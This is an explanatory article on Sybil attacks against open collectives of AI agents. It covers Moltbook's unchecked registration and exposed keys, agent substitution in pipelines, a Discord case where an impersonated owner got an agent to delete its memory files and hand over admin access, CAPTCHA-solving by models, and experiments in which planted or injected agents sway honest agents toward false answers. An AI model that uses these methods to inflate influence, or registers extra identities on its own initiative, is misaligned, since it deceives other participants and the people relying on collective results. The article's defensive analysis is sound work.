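# Sybil attacks on open multi-agent systems: membership lists, hardware-attested identity and zero-weight defaults

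## Entities, identities and influence in an open agent collective

In a Sybil attack, one operator takes part in a networked system under many identities and lets the other participants believe that each identity is a separate participant. The operator gains influence meant to be spread among many people or machines, such as extra votes in a ballot, ratings for a seller or voices in a discussion. File-sharing networks, anonymity networks and online shops have all faced such attacks, and groups of AI agents now face them too. An AI agent here is a language model inside a software loop, in which the model plans a step and the software carries it out with a tool and returns the result to the model. An open agent collective is a group of such agents that decide, rate or share information together, and that newcomers may join without the approval of a common authority.

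*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term for the forging of multiple identities in a peer-to-peer network. Brian Zill, Douceur's colleague at Microsoft Research, had suggested the name, which comes from F. R. Schreiber's book *Sybil* (1973), a case study of a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. An older term, pseudospoofing, had circulated on a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts but was never widely adopted.

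Douceur was worried about redundancy in systems where a computer does not trust its peers. Such a computer can store a file on several peers, so that no single bad machine can lose it, or split a confidential task among several, so that no single machine has access to all of it. Both precautions assume that the peers are separate machines. If the computer picks five names from a list and all five belong to the same machine, it has one copy of its file instead of five. A vote among agents depends on the same assumption, since the agreement of twenty participants counts for more than one participant's answer only if the twenty could have disagreed.

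*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) lists escape from punishment, as well as influence, among the things an attacker can gain this way. An operator whose identity has a bad record can drop it and return under a clean one. The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) also includes resource exhaustion, in which an attacker creates so many agents that they use up the storage or bandwidth legitimate users need.

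### Control of a key, persistence and distinctness

An entity is the person, organisation, or agent acting on its own behalf that controls a participant. An identity is the persistent name, usually a public key or an account, under which that participant appears to the others. Douceur pointed out that participants who have never met can observe only identities, so they have to guess at the entities behind them. A Sybil identity is an extra identity that an entity presents as an independent participant.

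Most identities in open systems rest on a key pair, two large numbers that a program can generate together in a fraction of a second without anyone's permission. The holder publishes one number, the public key, and keeps the other, the private key, secret. With the private key, the holder can sign any message by computing a short string, called a signature, that anyone can check against the public key. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. The identity itself can be a hash of the public key (a fixed-length fingerprint), as Douceur proposed.

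*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) discusses an internet standard called DPoP (Demonstration of Proof-of-Possession) as a safeguard for agents. An agent's software signs every web request with its private key, and the service accepts the agent's access token only with that signature. A thief who copies the token from a log file cannot use it without the key.

The service learns from the signature that the sender controls a particular key. If the same public key appears again next week with valid signatures, the service also learns about persistence, because the sender is either the same keyholder or somebody who has obtained the key. A track record can then start to build up around that key. Distinctness is a property of two identities, and it holds when different entities control them. An operator with fifty key pairs can produce valid signatures with every key and keep using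 them all for years, even though no two of those identities are distinct. Douceur remarked that most earlier research on electronic identity had dealt with persistence and unforgeability and had left distinctness aside.

Impersonation and Sybil attacks are easily confused because they are often grouped together. In the threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, both count as spoofing. An impersonator presents credentials it does not control, while a Sybil attacker presents many "distinct, individually-valid agent identities". Signature checks work well against impersonation but don't stop a Sybil attack, because each of the attacker's identities has its own valid key.

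A certificate is a third party's signed statement about a public key, for instance that the key belongs to a company with a certain name or, if a chip's maker signs it, that the key is inside a genuine chip (the starting point for hardware attestation). Anyone relying on the certificate has to trust the issuer and learns only what the issuer checked, which may be just an email address. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification can eliminate Sybil identities only if the issuer gives each entity exactly one, which in practice requires a manual or in-person procedure that is slow and expensive in a large system. The issuer also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities. Douceur proved that, under realistic conditions, preventing Sybil attacks requires such an authority, but offered no method for checking that each entity has only one identity.

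### From a new key to a counted vote

In a hypothetical collective, 20 honest agents, each run by a different operator, keep a shared list of software tools and vote on whether to add new ones. An honest agent follows the rules and votes according to its own assessment, which may be wrong. Another operator then adds k identities, where k could be one or a thousand.

Each of those identities goes through four stages before it has any effect. First, somebody creates it by generating a key pair or opening an account. The collective then admits it to a membership list, which may be an official registry or just each member's own local view of who counts as a participant. Next, the identity gets a weight, the factor by which its vote, rating or report counts in the collective result. Many groups never discuss weights, and in effect give every identity on the list a weight of one. Finally, the collective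 adds up votes, averages ratings, or lets a discussion run until most participants agree, and acts on the result.

If k is one, the newcomer is an ordinary twenty-first member. If k is larger and the operator passes the identities off as independent, all but one of them are Sybil identities. The honest members see 20 + k valid keys and cannot tell from the keys which ones belong to the same operator.

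A defence can act at any of these stages. A collective can make identities hard to create or admit agents selectively. It can also let anyone join and post but give newcomers' votes no weight until they pass a check, or use a counting rule that still works when a certain number of voters lie. Attackers can target the admission check itself. *Security of Internet of Agents* (2025) describes an adversary who quickly creates many virtual agents, either to form a majority in a group decision or to overload the system that verifies them.

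### Who governs the collective

How hard it is to establish distinctness depends a good deal on who is in charge. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government's industry department, sorts deployments into tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and trusts them because it knows where they came from. The Sybil problem hardly arises, because a company that starts 500 agents knows that there are 500 agents and one operator. The company can still mistake the agreement of 500 copies for 500 opinions, though nobody is deceiving it. Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw in an agent's specification will recur in every instance.

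Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, with rules that they have agreed among themselves or that a mediating party has set. Trust between them depends on this shared framework. Because the organisations sign up as members, the federation can estimate how many operators it has, and its rules can fix the number of votes each operator gets regardless of how many agents it runs. One owner could still sign up twice under different names, but that is a much smaller problem than one owner creating unlimited keys.

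In an open environment, no central body governs the participants, and strangers should distrust each other by default. The only governance comes from participants who voluntarily adopt common standards. Reid and colleagues find that nobody has the standing to issue identities to all agents. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have no reason to do so for anyone else's, and self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. They also find no convening authority, meaning a party that could require agents to carry an identity or order a shutdown across deployments. An agent can therefore cheat one partner and deal with the next under a new identity. Reputation scores would be the usual remedy, but Reid and colleagues know of no deployed reputation system that meets the requirements for resisting Sybil attacks.

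Reid and colleagues say that the technical standards for decentralised identifiers and signed credentials already exist, but that there is no widely trusted issuer. They compare this to the situation before Let's Encrypt, the free automated certificate authority that helped make encrypted web connections nearly universal. The comparison slightly understates the problem, because Let's Encrypt certifies only that an applicant controls a domain name, and a person with ten domains can have ten certificates. An exact equivalent for agents would give every agent a checkable key but would not show whether two agents belonged to different people. Elsewhere, Reid and colleagues do call for identity infrastructure that binds each agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents answer to the same one.

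The industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted described a fairly limited danger in mid-2026, with few organisations deliberately connecting agents to one another and most public-facing agents held to narrow tasks and strict guardrails. The chapter on open environments describes what could happen without forecasting it. Still, the gaps in identity infrastructure exist now, and there is some evidence of fabricated identities on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An organisation enters the open tier whenever it chooses to let its agents deal with unknown counterparties, which requires no new technology.

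### What is particular to AI agents

People were running fake accounts long before language models. The obvious change with agents is that anyone who has a model's weights can run many instances of it at once. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to hardware, and they note that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes. Existing infrastructure can tell those processes apart and give each its own short-lived certificate, but a collective that wants to hold a fair vote needs to count operators, not running processes.

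*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, puts the marginal cost of duplicating an agent's capabilities near zero and concludes that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct entities. It also argues that proof of personhood, a family of schemes that use biometrics or social ties to limit each human to one account, does not transfer to agents, because an agent has no body to scan. Reid and colleagues nevertheless list proof of personhood among their suggested controls. The two positions are compatible because Reid and colleagues would give each human principal at most one root credential and tie that person's agents to it. This seems the more promising route where there is a human to scan, though they concede that such checks are not easy to scale.

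*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the same difficulty about political representation for digital beings, if they turn out to have moral standing. It observes that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever of them copied themselves fastest.

It is even somewhat unclear what counts as one agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to some human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out separate AI agents with their own stable and coherent goals. Thin identity is mostly enough for a vote, since the worry is usually that a person or company is secretly controlling the agents. It is no longer enough when an agent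 acts without close supervision, because the agent itself can then be the entity behind several identities. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that registers extra identities on its own initiative because a better reputation score helps it do business.

Fluent conversation can also make Sybil identities harder to detect. The peers in Douceur's network exchanged protocol messages, whereas modern agents often communicate in free-form language, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) stresses. An operator can have each of its k identities argue for the same conclusion in a different tone and with different reasons. Looking for suspiciously similar members may catch a lazy attacker, but it is a weak test against a careful one because, according to the same paper, coordination between agents can be indistinguishable from harmless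 interaction even to an observer who sees every message.

Agents can also register themselves. In AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, frontier models built a public contact page for other agents and signed up to agent registries such as Mycelnet. They did no harm, but this shows that agents can create identities and get them admitted without a person carrying out either step. *AgentDID* (2026) similarly points out that identity systems that assume somebody has registered every participant in advance do not suit agents that other software generates on the fly.

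Having many identities is not suspicious in itself. The developer of Kimi K2.5, a model that Arbel and colleagues cite, advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents for a single complex task, and commercial coding tools routinely run several worker agents in parallel. Giving each agent its own identity can be good practice. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations do so, while the rest use shared keys or borrowed human credentials, which they consider a failing. The twenty-first operator in the example might be a research firm with k agents working on k tasks. If the firm declares them, the other members can agree to count it once, but if it lets them pass for k unrelated operators, it is carrying out a Sybil attack, even though the keys are the same.

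## How one operator gets many identities into a collective

An operator rarely has to break cryptography to bring many identities into a collective. The collective usually verifies a true fact about a newcomer, such as that it holds a valid access key, and then infers more than that fact supports.

### Free registration

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents may post, comment and vote, while their owners watch. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours (Li, *The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026). Meta agreed to buy it in March (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). A Moltbook agent identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that its software sends with every request.

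*Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security firm Wiz, examines a database that Moltbook had left open to anyone on the internet. The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz found no limit on how fast one person could register agents, and no test of whether an "agent" was a language model or a person with a script. A researcher at Tenable, another security firm, registered several accounts in February, posed as a bot, and reported that no one seemed to notice.

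Moltbook had no effective check on whether two accounts belonged to different operators, and much of the public mistook the number of accounts for the number of participants. The ratio of agents to owners shows how large that mistake was, but it is much weaker evidence of how many agents a typical owner had. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of activity on the site, links 2,328 agents to the X account of Moltbook's founder, who created many of them for maintenance and testing, and no more than four to any other X account. If each of the 17,000 owners had four agents, they and the founder would account for only about 70,000. The other 1.4 million must either lie outside MoltGraph's data or have had no owner attached. The second explanation is plausible because each agent's record in the database contained a separate token for claiming ownership of it. Moltbook's own count at the end of April 2026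 also listed only about 205,000 of its 2.9 million agents as human-verified.

The ratio does not show whether owners passed their agents off as independent, so it is not evidence of an attack either. Wiz attributed the ratio mostly to how new such platforms are.

The behavior of some accounts is better evidence. Li found that four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments in the initial observation period, nearly all of them on a single day. Li also found 877 posts where at least two of the four had commented, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Li concludes that one person ran all four, but also reports that their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which could mean several operators or deliberately varied prompts. The timing is good evidence that the accounts shared a script, and somewhat weaker evidence that they shared an owner.

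Identical text can also be misleading evidence of a single operator. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a message posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names as the largest coordinated operation on the site. But the message was a fixed command for minting a crypto token, so 136 separate owners who wanted the token would presumably have posted the same text. *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents coordinated campaigns that could produce thousands of posts within minutes.

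Later measurements by another security firm, Zenity Labs, give some idea of how many agents were active. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how the firm's researchers posted messages with a harmless link and logged who followed it. In less than a week they recorded about 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 IP addresses in over 70 countries. The number of IP addresses can differ from the number of agents, because one server can run dozens of agents and one agent can change address. Zenity Labs also calls the figure a lower bound, because new posts sank out of view within minutes. Li counted 55,932 agents that posted or commented over fourteen days. Both numbers are a small fraction of 1.5 million.

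The same campaign was also a small, harmless Sybil attack. Moltbook promoted a model of one agent per human, tied to email and social media accounts, but these are easy to create. Zenity Labs ran several Moltbook accounts from one place and had them upvote each other's posts. One post collected 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the firm's own accounts. An agent reading that score could not have known that any of the upvotes came from the post's author. Moltbook did limit how often each account could post, but an operator can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts.

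### Taking over a position in a pipeline

Some groups of agents have no registration. In an orchestrated pipeline, a coordinating agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among specialised agents, such as a researcher, a coder and a reviewer, and passes their outputs along. The execution graph records which agent hands its work to which. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, point out that current frameworks identify an agent only by its position in this graph. In what they call silent agent substitution, the orchestrator retries a failed call and accepts whatever process answers at that position.

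They also state formally what a sound system would require. Let a be the legitimate agent, ρ its position in the graph, and p the process that answers there. Then the system should treat p as a only under this condition:

id(p) = a if and only if verify(p, a) = 1

Here verify is a cryptographic check of a lasting credential that belongs to a. In current frameworks, according to the study, a different rule holds for an attacker's process p*:

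id(p*) = a whenever p* responds at ρ, even though verify(p*, a) = 0

The orchestrator does not check the sender's credentials, so it attributes any reply in the right place and format to the agent it assigned, even though something else could have sent it.

Bappy and colleagues examined 147 traces, or recorded runs, of agents working on two standard benchmarks, GAIA and SWE-Bench Lite. Human annotators had already labelled 836 errors in these traces. Bappy and colleagues assigned 131 of the errors, in 77 traces, to the identity weakness. In 45 traces, agents repeated a tool call after an error and nothing verified that the retry reached the same endpoint.

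None of the 147 traces involved an attacker, so the 45 show only opportunities for substitution, and they may not be good ones. The weakness appeared in 84% of the SWE-Bench traces and 44% of the GAIA traces, but the SWE-Bench runs used a single agent working on a code repository. That agent was retrying a tool, and there was no other agent for an attacker to replace.

Bappy and colleagues then simulated the attack in a pipeline of ten agents, using three different language models in turn. Other agents accepted the substitute's output and passed it on in 76% to 78% of attempts, depending on the model. This narrow range supports their view that the fault lies in the pipeline's design and that a better model would not fix it. The attack damaged final answers less than the other attacks they tried, because the reviewing agents filtered out some of the false content. They assume that the attacker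 can get a process to answer at the right position. The attacker would probably have to break in to do this if a company runs the whole pipeline on its own machines, but it is easier if outside parties supply some of the agents.

The study calls substitution a Sybil attack, although when the attacker takes only one position it is closer to impersonation, because the attacker replaces a member without adding one. In the harder variants of the simulation, the attacker's processes took two of three parallel positions. An orchestrator that compared the three answers could mistake one operator's view for the majority view.

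### Taking over an existing member

An attacker who takes over an established identity also gets its history, and so avoids the collective's restrictions on newcomers. Moltbook's open database contained the API key of every registered agent, including those with the highest reputation scores, and Wiz concluded that an attacker could hijack any account on the site with a single request. Wiz could also edit other people's posts, and changed one to demonstrate this. Moltbook closed the holes within a few hours of Wiz's first message on 31 January. Wiz does not report that anyone used the keys for a mass takeover, but says the exposure casts doubt on the posts, votes and scores from that period.

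An API key of this kind works for anyone who has a copy. Moltbook never checked whether the sender was the agent that first received the key, so it would have credited a stranger's post to the agent's owner. If it had stored only public keys and required a signature on each request, nobody could have used the leaked table to impersonate an agent.

An attacker can sometimes take over an identity just by copying its display name. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that they could reach through the chat service Discord. One researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent checked the permanent Discord user ID behind the name, saw that it was wrong, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There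 the agent had no memory of the earlier exchange, judged by the name and the tone of the conversation, and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted the files that held its memory and configuration and handed over administrative access.

This is a single case, and several researchers had failed at the same trick before one succeeded. Still, the agent could make the right comparison but didn't make it the second time. *Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, though this only helps on platforms that have such an ID.

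*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on how agents obtain approval for risky actions, describes another incident from the exercise. Two agents rightly distrusted an email that claimed to come from their owner, but they then asked the owner's Discord account to confirm its own identity, even though that account might have been the compromised one. A confirmation is useful only if it comes through a channel that the suspected impostor does not control.

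Identifiers derived from keys deal with false names quite well. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* works through an example in which a rival agent tries to impersonate a well-regarded trading agent. If the rival presents the trading agent's identifier, the signature check fails. If it presents its own valid identifier and claims to be the trading agent, much as the false Chris did, the other party can look up the identifier in the registry and find the rival's entry. This protection depends on the other party doing the lookup, which the agent in the Discord case skipped.

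### Leaving and returning under a new name

An operator can also use identities one after another, dropping each once it has a bad record. This works if the collective doesn't check whether a newcomer has been a member before, and so treats the lack of a bad record as a sign that there was no bad behaviour. Limiting each operator to one identity at a time would not prevent this, because the operator never has two at once.

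There is little direct evidence of this among AI agents, partly because a successful return leaves nothing to see. Moltbook's penalties at least left the way open. When Zenity Labs reposted a message, the site suspended the account for 24 hours, and it suspended accounts for a week after further violations. These penalties applied to the account and not to the people behind it, who could easily have opened another. (Zenity Labs reports that it varied its wording to avoid suspensions, and does not say that it used new accounts to get around one.)

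An observer cannot tell from an account's silence whether its operator has quit or switched to a new name. In Li's data, the four accounts that had written a third of the comments effectively went silent after 5 February, and new high-volume accounts partly took their place. The same operator may have run the new accounts, or other people may have started doing the same thing. Of the 629 agents that Li had classified as autonomous in the initial period, 474 never posted again. Li suspects that many were experiments that their owners had abandoned, which seems likely, but some owners may have switched names instead.

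Many sites use waiting periods to discourage operators from starting over with new accounts. Moltbook limited a new agent to one post every two hours, then relaxed this to one every 30 minutes after the first day. This slows an operator who registers a new account only after a suspension, but it does much less against one who keeps spare accounts ready. Zenity Labs, for example, let its accounts age past the first day before using them. Waiting periods also slow every honest newcomer.

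### Agents that enrol themselves

A person could have filled in every form in the routes described so far. If agents can fill in the forms themselves, the number of identities is no longer limited by how many forms a person is willing to complete. Many websites try to prevent automated registration with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight AI models on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA, such as dragging a slider into place or clicking icons in a given order. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the puzzles on clean pages, 79% when the page contained distracting material and 62% on harder versions. In a stricter test, the system accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and movements fitted a genuine attempt to solve the puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best under that rule, at 45%, while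 Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24% on the same kinds of puzzle.

Song and colleagues conclude that agents are not yet reliable substitutes for humans at such checkpoints. However, an attacker who can retry does not need a reliable agent. An agent that passes 45% of the time will get in about 83% of the time if it has three independent tries. The 45% is an average over different puzzles, so a site that used only the hardest kind would keep out more agents, but developers have since released stronger models than those tested. The larger uncertainty is that the test ran in a simulator, which did not reproduce everything that live services use to detect bots. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) examined widely deployed live checks and found that acceptance of an agent depended heavily on the state of the browser and account it presented.

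In September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails whose senders describe themselves as autonomous AI agents (*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier 2026). Schneier does not confirm that agents wrote the emails or that the events in them took place. The first sender claimed to have spent about twenty hours trying to earn a few dollars online. It said that identity verification had never stopped it, but that CAPTCHAs, suspicion of data-centre addresses, minimum account ages and payment delays had stopped it earlier in the process. According to the email, a marketplace for AI agents accepted a key that was thirty seconds old, but the only task that paid quickly enough required a larger stake than the sender could afford. The sender also complained that websites turned it away even when it openly declared itself an AI, which rewards agents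 for hiding what they are.

The second sender reported a survey of Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion servers. Of the 477 servers that responded, 257 required a written application. Eight of those application forms contained an instruction meant to expose language models that followed it. The sender said this catches only naive models.

None of these checks fully suits an open agent collective. A test that keeps machines out would also keep out the intended members. Even a perfect test for humans would not show that applicants are distinct, because one person can pass it fifty times. The collective has no check that a separate operator is behind each application and authorised it. Without one, members will treat fifty new accounts as fifty separate decisions to join, when a single agent may have opened them all in pursuit of some other goal.

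### What a hardware-rooted key would change

A hardware-rooted key is a private key inside a chip designed never to release it, together with a certificate that leads back to the chip's maker. An operator can't generate chips the way it generates ordinary keys. How much this helps depends on the route by which the operator gets its identities into the collective, and for some routes an ordinary software key would be enough.

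| Route | Missing check | Would a hardware-rooted key address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Free registration | Whether two accounts belong to different operators | Partly. If the collective accepts one identity per chip, each extra identity requires another device, but one operator can own many devices. |
| Taking over a pipeline position | Whether the process that answers is the agent originally assigned | Yes, if the orchestrator checks the key on every call, including retries. A software key would also stop a substitute that has no copy of it. |
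| Using exposed credentials | Whether the sender is the member who first received the credential | Largely. A leaked database would contain no usable secret, but an intruder on the member's own machine could still have the chip sign messages. |
| Copying a display name | Whether the name matches a permanent identifier | Only if the other party checks the key and ignores the name. A software key does this equally well. |
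| Returning under a new name | Whether the newcomer was a member before | Partly. The collective can exclude the chip, and the operator then needs a different one. |
| Self-enrolment by agents | Whether a separate operator stands behind each application | Partly. An agent can enrol only as many identities as it has chips within reach, but the key does not show who authorised it. |

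## What counterfeit members do to votes, consensus and discussion

Suppose the 20 honest agents that keep the shared tool list have admitted k identities that one operator runs. The operator's options then depend on how the collective makes decisions.

### Votes and averages

If 20 honest agents and the operator's k identities each have one vote, the operator's share of the total is k/(20 + k). One identity gives the operator 4.8% of the votes, and 21 give it 51.2%. The number of identities the operator needs to decide a vote depends on the voting rule and on how much the honest agents agree with each other.

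| What the operator wants | How the honest agents vote | Identities needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a tool by simple majority | All 20 against | 21 | 21 to 20 |
| Add a tool by simple majority | 8 for, 12 against | 5 | 13 to 12 |
| Add a tool by a two-thirds majority | All 20 against | 40 | 40 of 60 votes |
| Block a tool that needs two-thirds | All 20 for | 11 | 20 of 31 votes, or 64.5% |

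Under a simple majority rule, the operator needs one more identity than the margin against it. The 20-to-0 case is the hardest it can face, and the margin will often be smaller because honest agents disagree and some won't vote. A two-thirds rule makes it harder to force a tool onto the list but easier to keep one off.

Averaged ratings have no threshold, so every extra identity can shift the result. If all 20 honest agents rate a tool 2 out of 5 and the operator's k identities all rate it 5, the average is (40 + 5k)/(20 + k). Ten identities bring it to 3, and 20 bring it to 3.5. The median stays at 2 up to k = 19 but reaches 5 at k = 21.

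Thresholds like these would deter an operator that had to pay for each identity. When keys are free, the step from 5 identities to 40 costs almost nothing. (If unverified identities had zero weight, k would drop out of all these formulas.)

### Byzantine agreement

A collective without a central server has a harder problem than counting. Each member keeps its own copy of the list, and all honest copies must end up the same even though messages may arrive late and some members may lie. A Byzantine participant is one that may deviate from the protocol in any way, including by telling different members different things. Classical protocols for this problem need

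n ≥ 3f + 1

where n is the number of participants and f is the number that may be faulty. Cui and Du (2025), in *MAD-Spear*, use this condition as a yardstick for debates among language models.

A member can't wait for everyone, because f faulty members may never answer, so it has to act once a quorum of n − f members has given it the same answer. Two honest members may hear from different quorums, but any two quorums share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members. If all the shared members were faulty, they could tell one honest member "add" and the other "reject", and each would act on what it heard. To prevent this, the overlap must contain at least one honest member, so n − 2f must be greater than f, which gives the condition n > 3f.

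In the example, n is 20 + k and f is k. The condition becomes 20 + k ≥ 3k + 1, which holds up to k = 9. The tenth identity breaks it, because a group with 10 faulty members needs at least 31 participants and this one has 30.

With 30 members, the collective can rely only on the 20 honest ones to answer, so its quorum can be at most 20. Suppose the honest agents are split, with ten for a tool and ten against it. The operator's ten identities tell the first group "add" and the second group "reject". Each honest agent now counts 20 matching answers and acts, and the collective has two different lists. A quorum of 21 would prevent this split, but then the operator could block every decision by keeping its identities silent. (Protocols that can rely on signed messages and a known limit on delays tolerate more faults, but an open network can rarely guarantee such a limit.)

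The operator therefore needs ten identities to break agreement and 21 to outvote a unanimous collective. More generally, it can break agreement once it has half as many identities as there are honest members.

The n and f in this condition are numbers of identities, because a protocol has nothing else to count. Expecting f to stay small assumes that members fail independently. If 30 machines belong to 30 operators, an attacker has to break into ten of them separately, which is difficult. If one operator holds ten of the 30 keys, that operator can make all ten faulty at once. The mathematics is still correct, but the collective's estimate of f is wrong.

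Groups of language-model agents often have no agreed quorum. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, had a professor's agent arrange a meeting with the agents of three teaching assistants in a group chat. When all the agents were honest, they booked a meeting in 90% of runs in each of two model set-ups. When one assistant's agent kept replying promptly with excuses, the rate fell to 0% in one set-up and 30% in the other. Chugh and colleagues attribute this to the task description, which didn't say how many participants were enough or who could postpone the meeting. In a group that waits for everybody, one valid identity is enough to block a decision, so Sybil identities give an attacker no extra power to block it.

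### A ten-agent discussion with one or three attackers

When agents talk before they decide, counterfeit members can change how the honest ones vote. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in groups of ten agents that all ran on the same model. Each group discussed one factual question for 16 rounds, and every agent spoke once per round in shuffled order.

Zero, one or three of the ten agents were Sybils, instructed to argue for the same false answer. They were told to state it confidently, push back politely against doubt, support anyone who leaned their way, and never invent sources. The other agents had ordinary personas, such as a historian or an engineer, and no warning that anyone might mislead them. One question asked where Jan van de Cappelle was born. The true answer is Amsterdam, and the attackers argued for Orchies. Huang and colleagues used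 six models and 143 questions, and kept only questions to which a separate screening model almost never gave the false answer unprompted.

After every round, Huang and colleagues also asked each honest agent the question privately. The agent saw the last five rounds of discussion, and the others never saw its reply. Another language model then labelled the private reply as true, false, mixed or uncertain, and labelled the agent's public message by whether it endorsed, rejected, hedged on or ignored the false claim. The researchers call the private reply a belief, meaning only the answer an agent gives from its current context.

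Without an attacker, 0.6% of honest agents ended with the false answer, compared with 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three. The three-attacker results ranged from 27% to 81% across combinations of model and dataset. The agents changed their answers quickly, with about 80% of the eventual effect in place by the fourth round.

With three attackers, honest agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%, so the public discussion showed little of the attackers' influence. In many of the other turns, they hedged or ignored the claim. Agents that still gave the true answer in private openly rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns.

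The private question asked agents to draw on "what was discussed", so an agent that gave a false answer might only have been reporting the conversation. Huang and colleagues therefore asked a sample of the agents which answer they themselves thought correct, and the share of false answers fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. A second judge model gave most of the private answers the same labels. The public figures are less certain because a judge can easily miss an implied endorsement, so the gap between public and private answers may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

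Huang and colleagues held no vote, but with three attackers, about four of the seven honest agents on average finished with the false answer. If everyone had voted as they answered in private, the false answer would have won by about seven votes to three. Ignoring the attackers' votes would still have left it ahead by four to three, because the attackers had persuaded a majority of the honest members. This would not have happened with the most resistant models, because most of the honest agents running on them did not adopt the false answer.

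A collective could instead ask another model to read the arguments and pick the best answer, but attackers can mislead that model too. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) describes a three-member council with two adversarial members. The third member began with the right answer, then switched when the other two challenged it. A majority vote and a model that combined the members' arguments both returned the wrong answer. The paper also warns that some agents switch because a question is hard, not because they were persuaded. This matters less for Huang and colleagues' results, because almost no agents in their groups reached the false answer without an attacker.

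### One debater posing as several

Cui and Du studied a Sybil attack that leaves the membership list unchanged. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Cui and Du used four agents and assumed that an attacker could plant instructions in the outside material that one of them read. Those instructions made the agent ignore its peers and write a message that looked like answers from two agents, both giving the same wrong result. The debate software labeled each participant's answer "One agent solution:", and the compromised agent copied that label.

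The three honest agents then saw at least two wrong answers that appeared to come from different participants. Accuracy after three rounds fell from 100% to 26.67% on one set of arithmetic problems, and from 86.67% to 46.67% on a set of questions about logical fallacies. Across two sets of arithmetic problems, the attack made the group fail 56.66% of the time, compared with 6.67% for an older attack that tells an agent to repeat its previous action. The new attack also roughly tripled the text the agents produced, because the honest agents kept rechecking their work.

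Cui and Du then put one compromised agent in a group of six and found that the attack was no weaker. They take this as a sign that the one-third condition gives debates little protection. This seems right, because the condition limits the number of faulty participants, and here one faulty participant could pose as any number of participants.

The experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the number of voices, because the planted text also gave the false answers a very high confidence level and described their supposed authors as "the most widely recognized and powerful agents". Cui and Du didn't test a compromised agent that made the same claims under a single name. The test sets also appear to have been small, since the main accuracy figures are all multiples of one fifteenth.

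A fairly simple fix should stop this version of the attack. If the software attaches each sender's name outside the text of the message, and agents treat everything in one message as one participant's view, a copied label has no effect. An operator with several real identities on the list would still get past this fix.

### The number of voices and what they say

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the first attacker has the most effect. One attacker converted 44.8% of the honest agents, and two more raised this by only about 16 percentage points. When the researchers paired one attacker with one honest agent, the honest agent ended with the false answer in 45.6% of pairs, compared with 39.3% of honest agents in groups of ten on the same questions. The difference was not statistically significant. The attacker wrote half of the messages in a pair but only a tenth in a group, so its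 share of the conversation made little difference on average.

Models varied widely around that average. Honest peers protected GPT-OSS-120B, which ended with the false answer 83.3% of the time when alone with the attacker and 45.9% in a group. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worse in a group, at 70.7% compared with 46.7% alone. Honest agents that adopt the false answer can also spread it. The chance that an agent switched in a given round rose from 9% when no honest peer had switched to 66% when five or more had. Some of this rise is probably due to differences between questions, since a question that misleads five agents is likely to mislead a sixth.

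Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, varied the number of attackers in smaller steps. Twelve agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, acted as security monitors, deciding whether to escalate an alert to a human or dismiss it. They met in random pairs, and each remembered its last five encounters. The attackers always chose to dismiss and gave the same justification each time, under the title of a senior expert. The honest agents' average probability of dismissing a borderline alert was 60.6% with two attackers, 65.8% with four and 68.5% with five.

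The curve is nearly straight, at about 2.6 percentage points per additional attacker, with no tipping point over this range. There were only four runs for each number of attackers, so the step from four to five attackers could be noise. The instructions also encouraged conformity by telling agents they would gain 100 points for matching their partner and lose 50 for differing.

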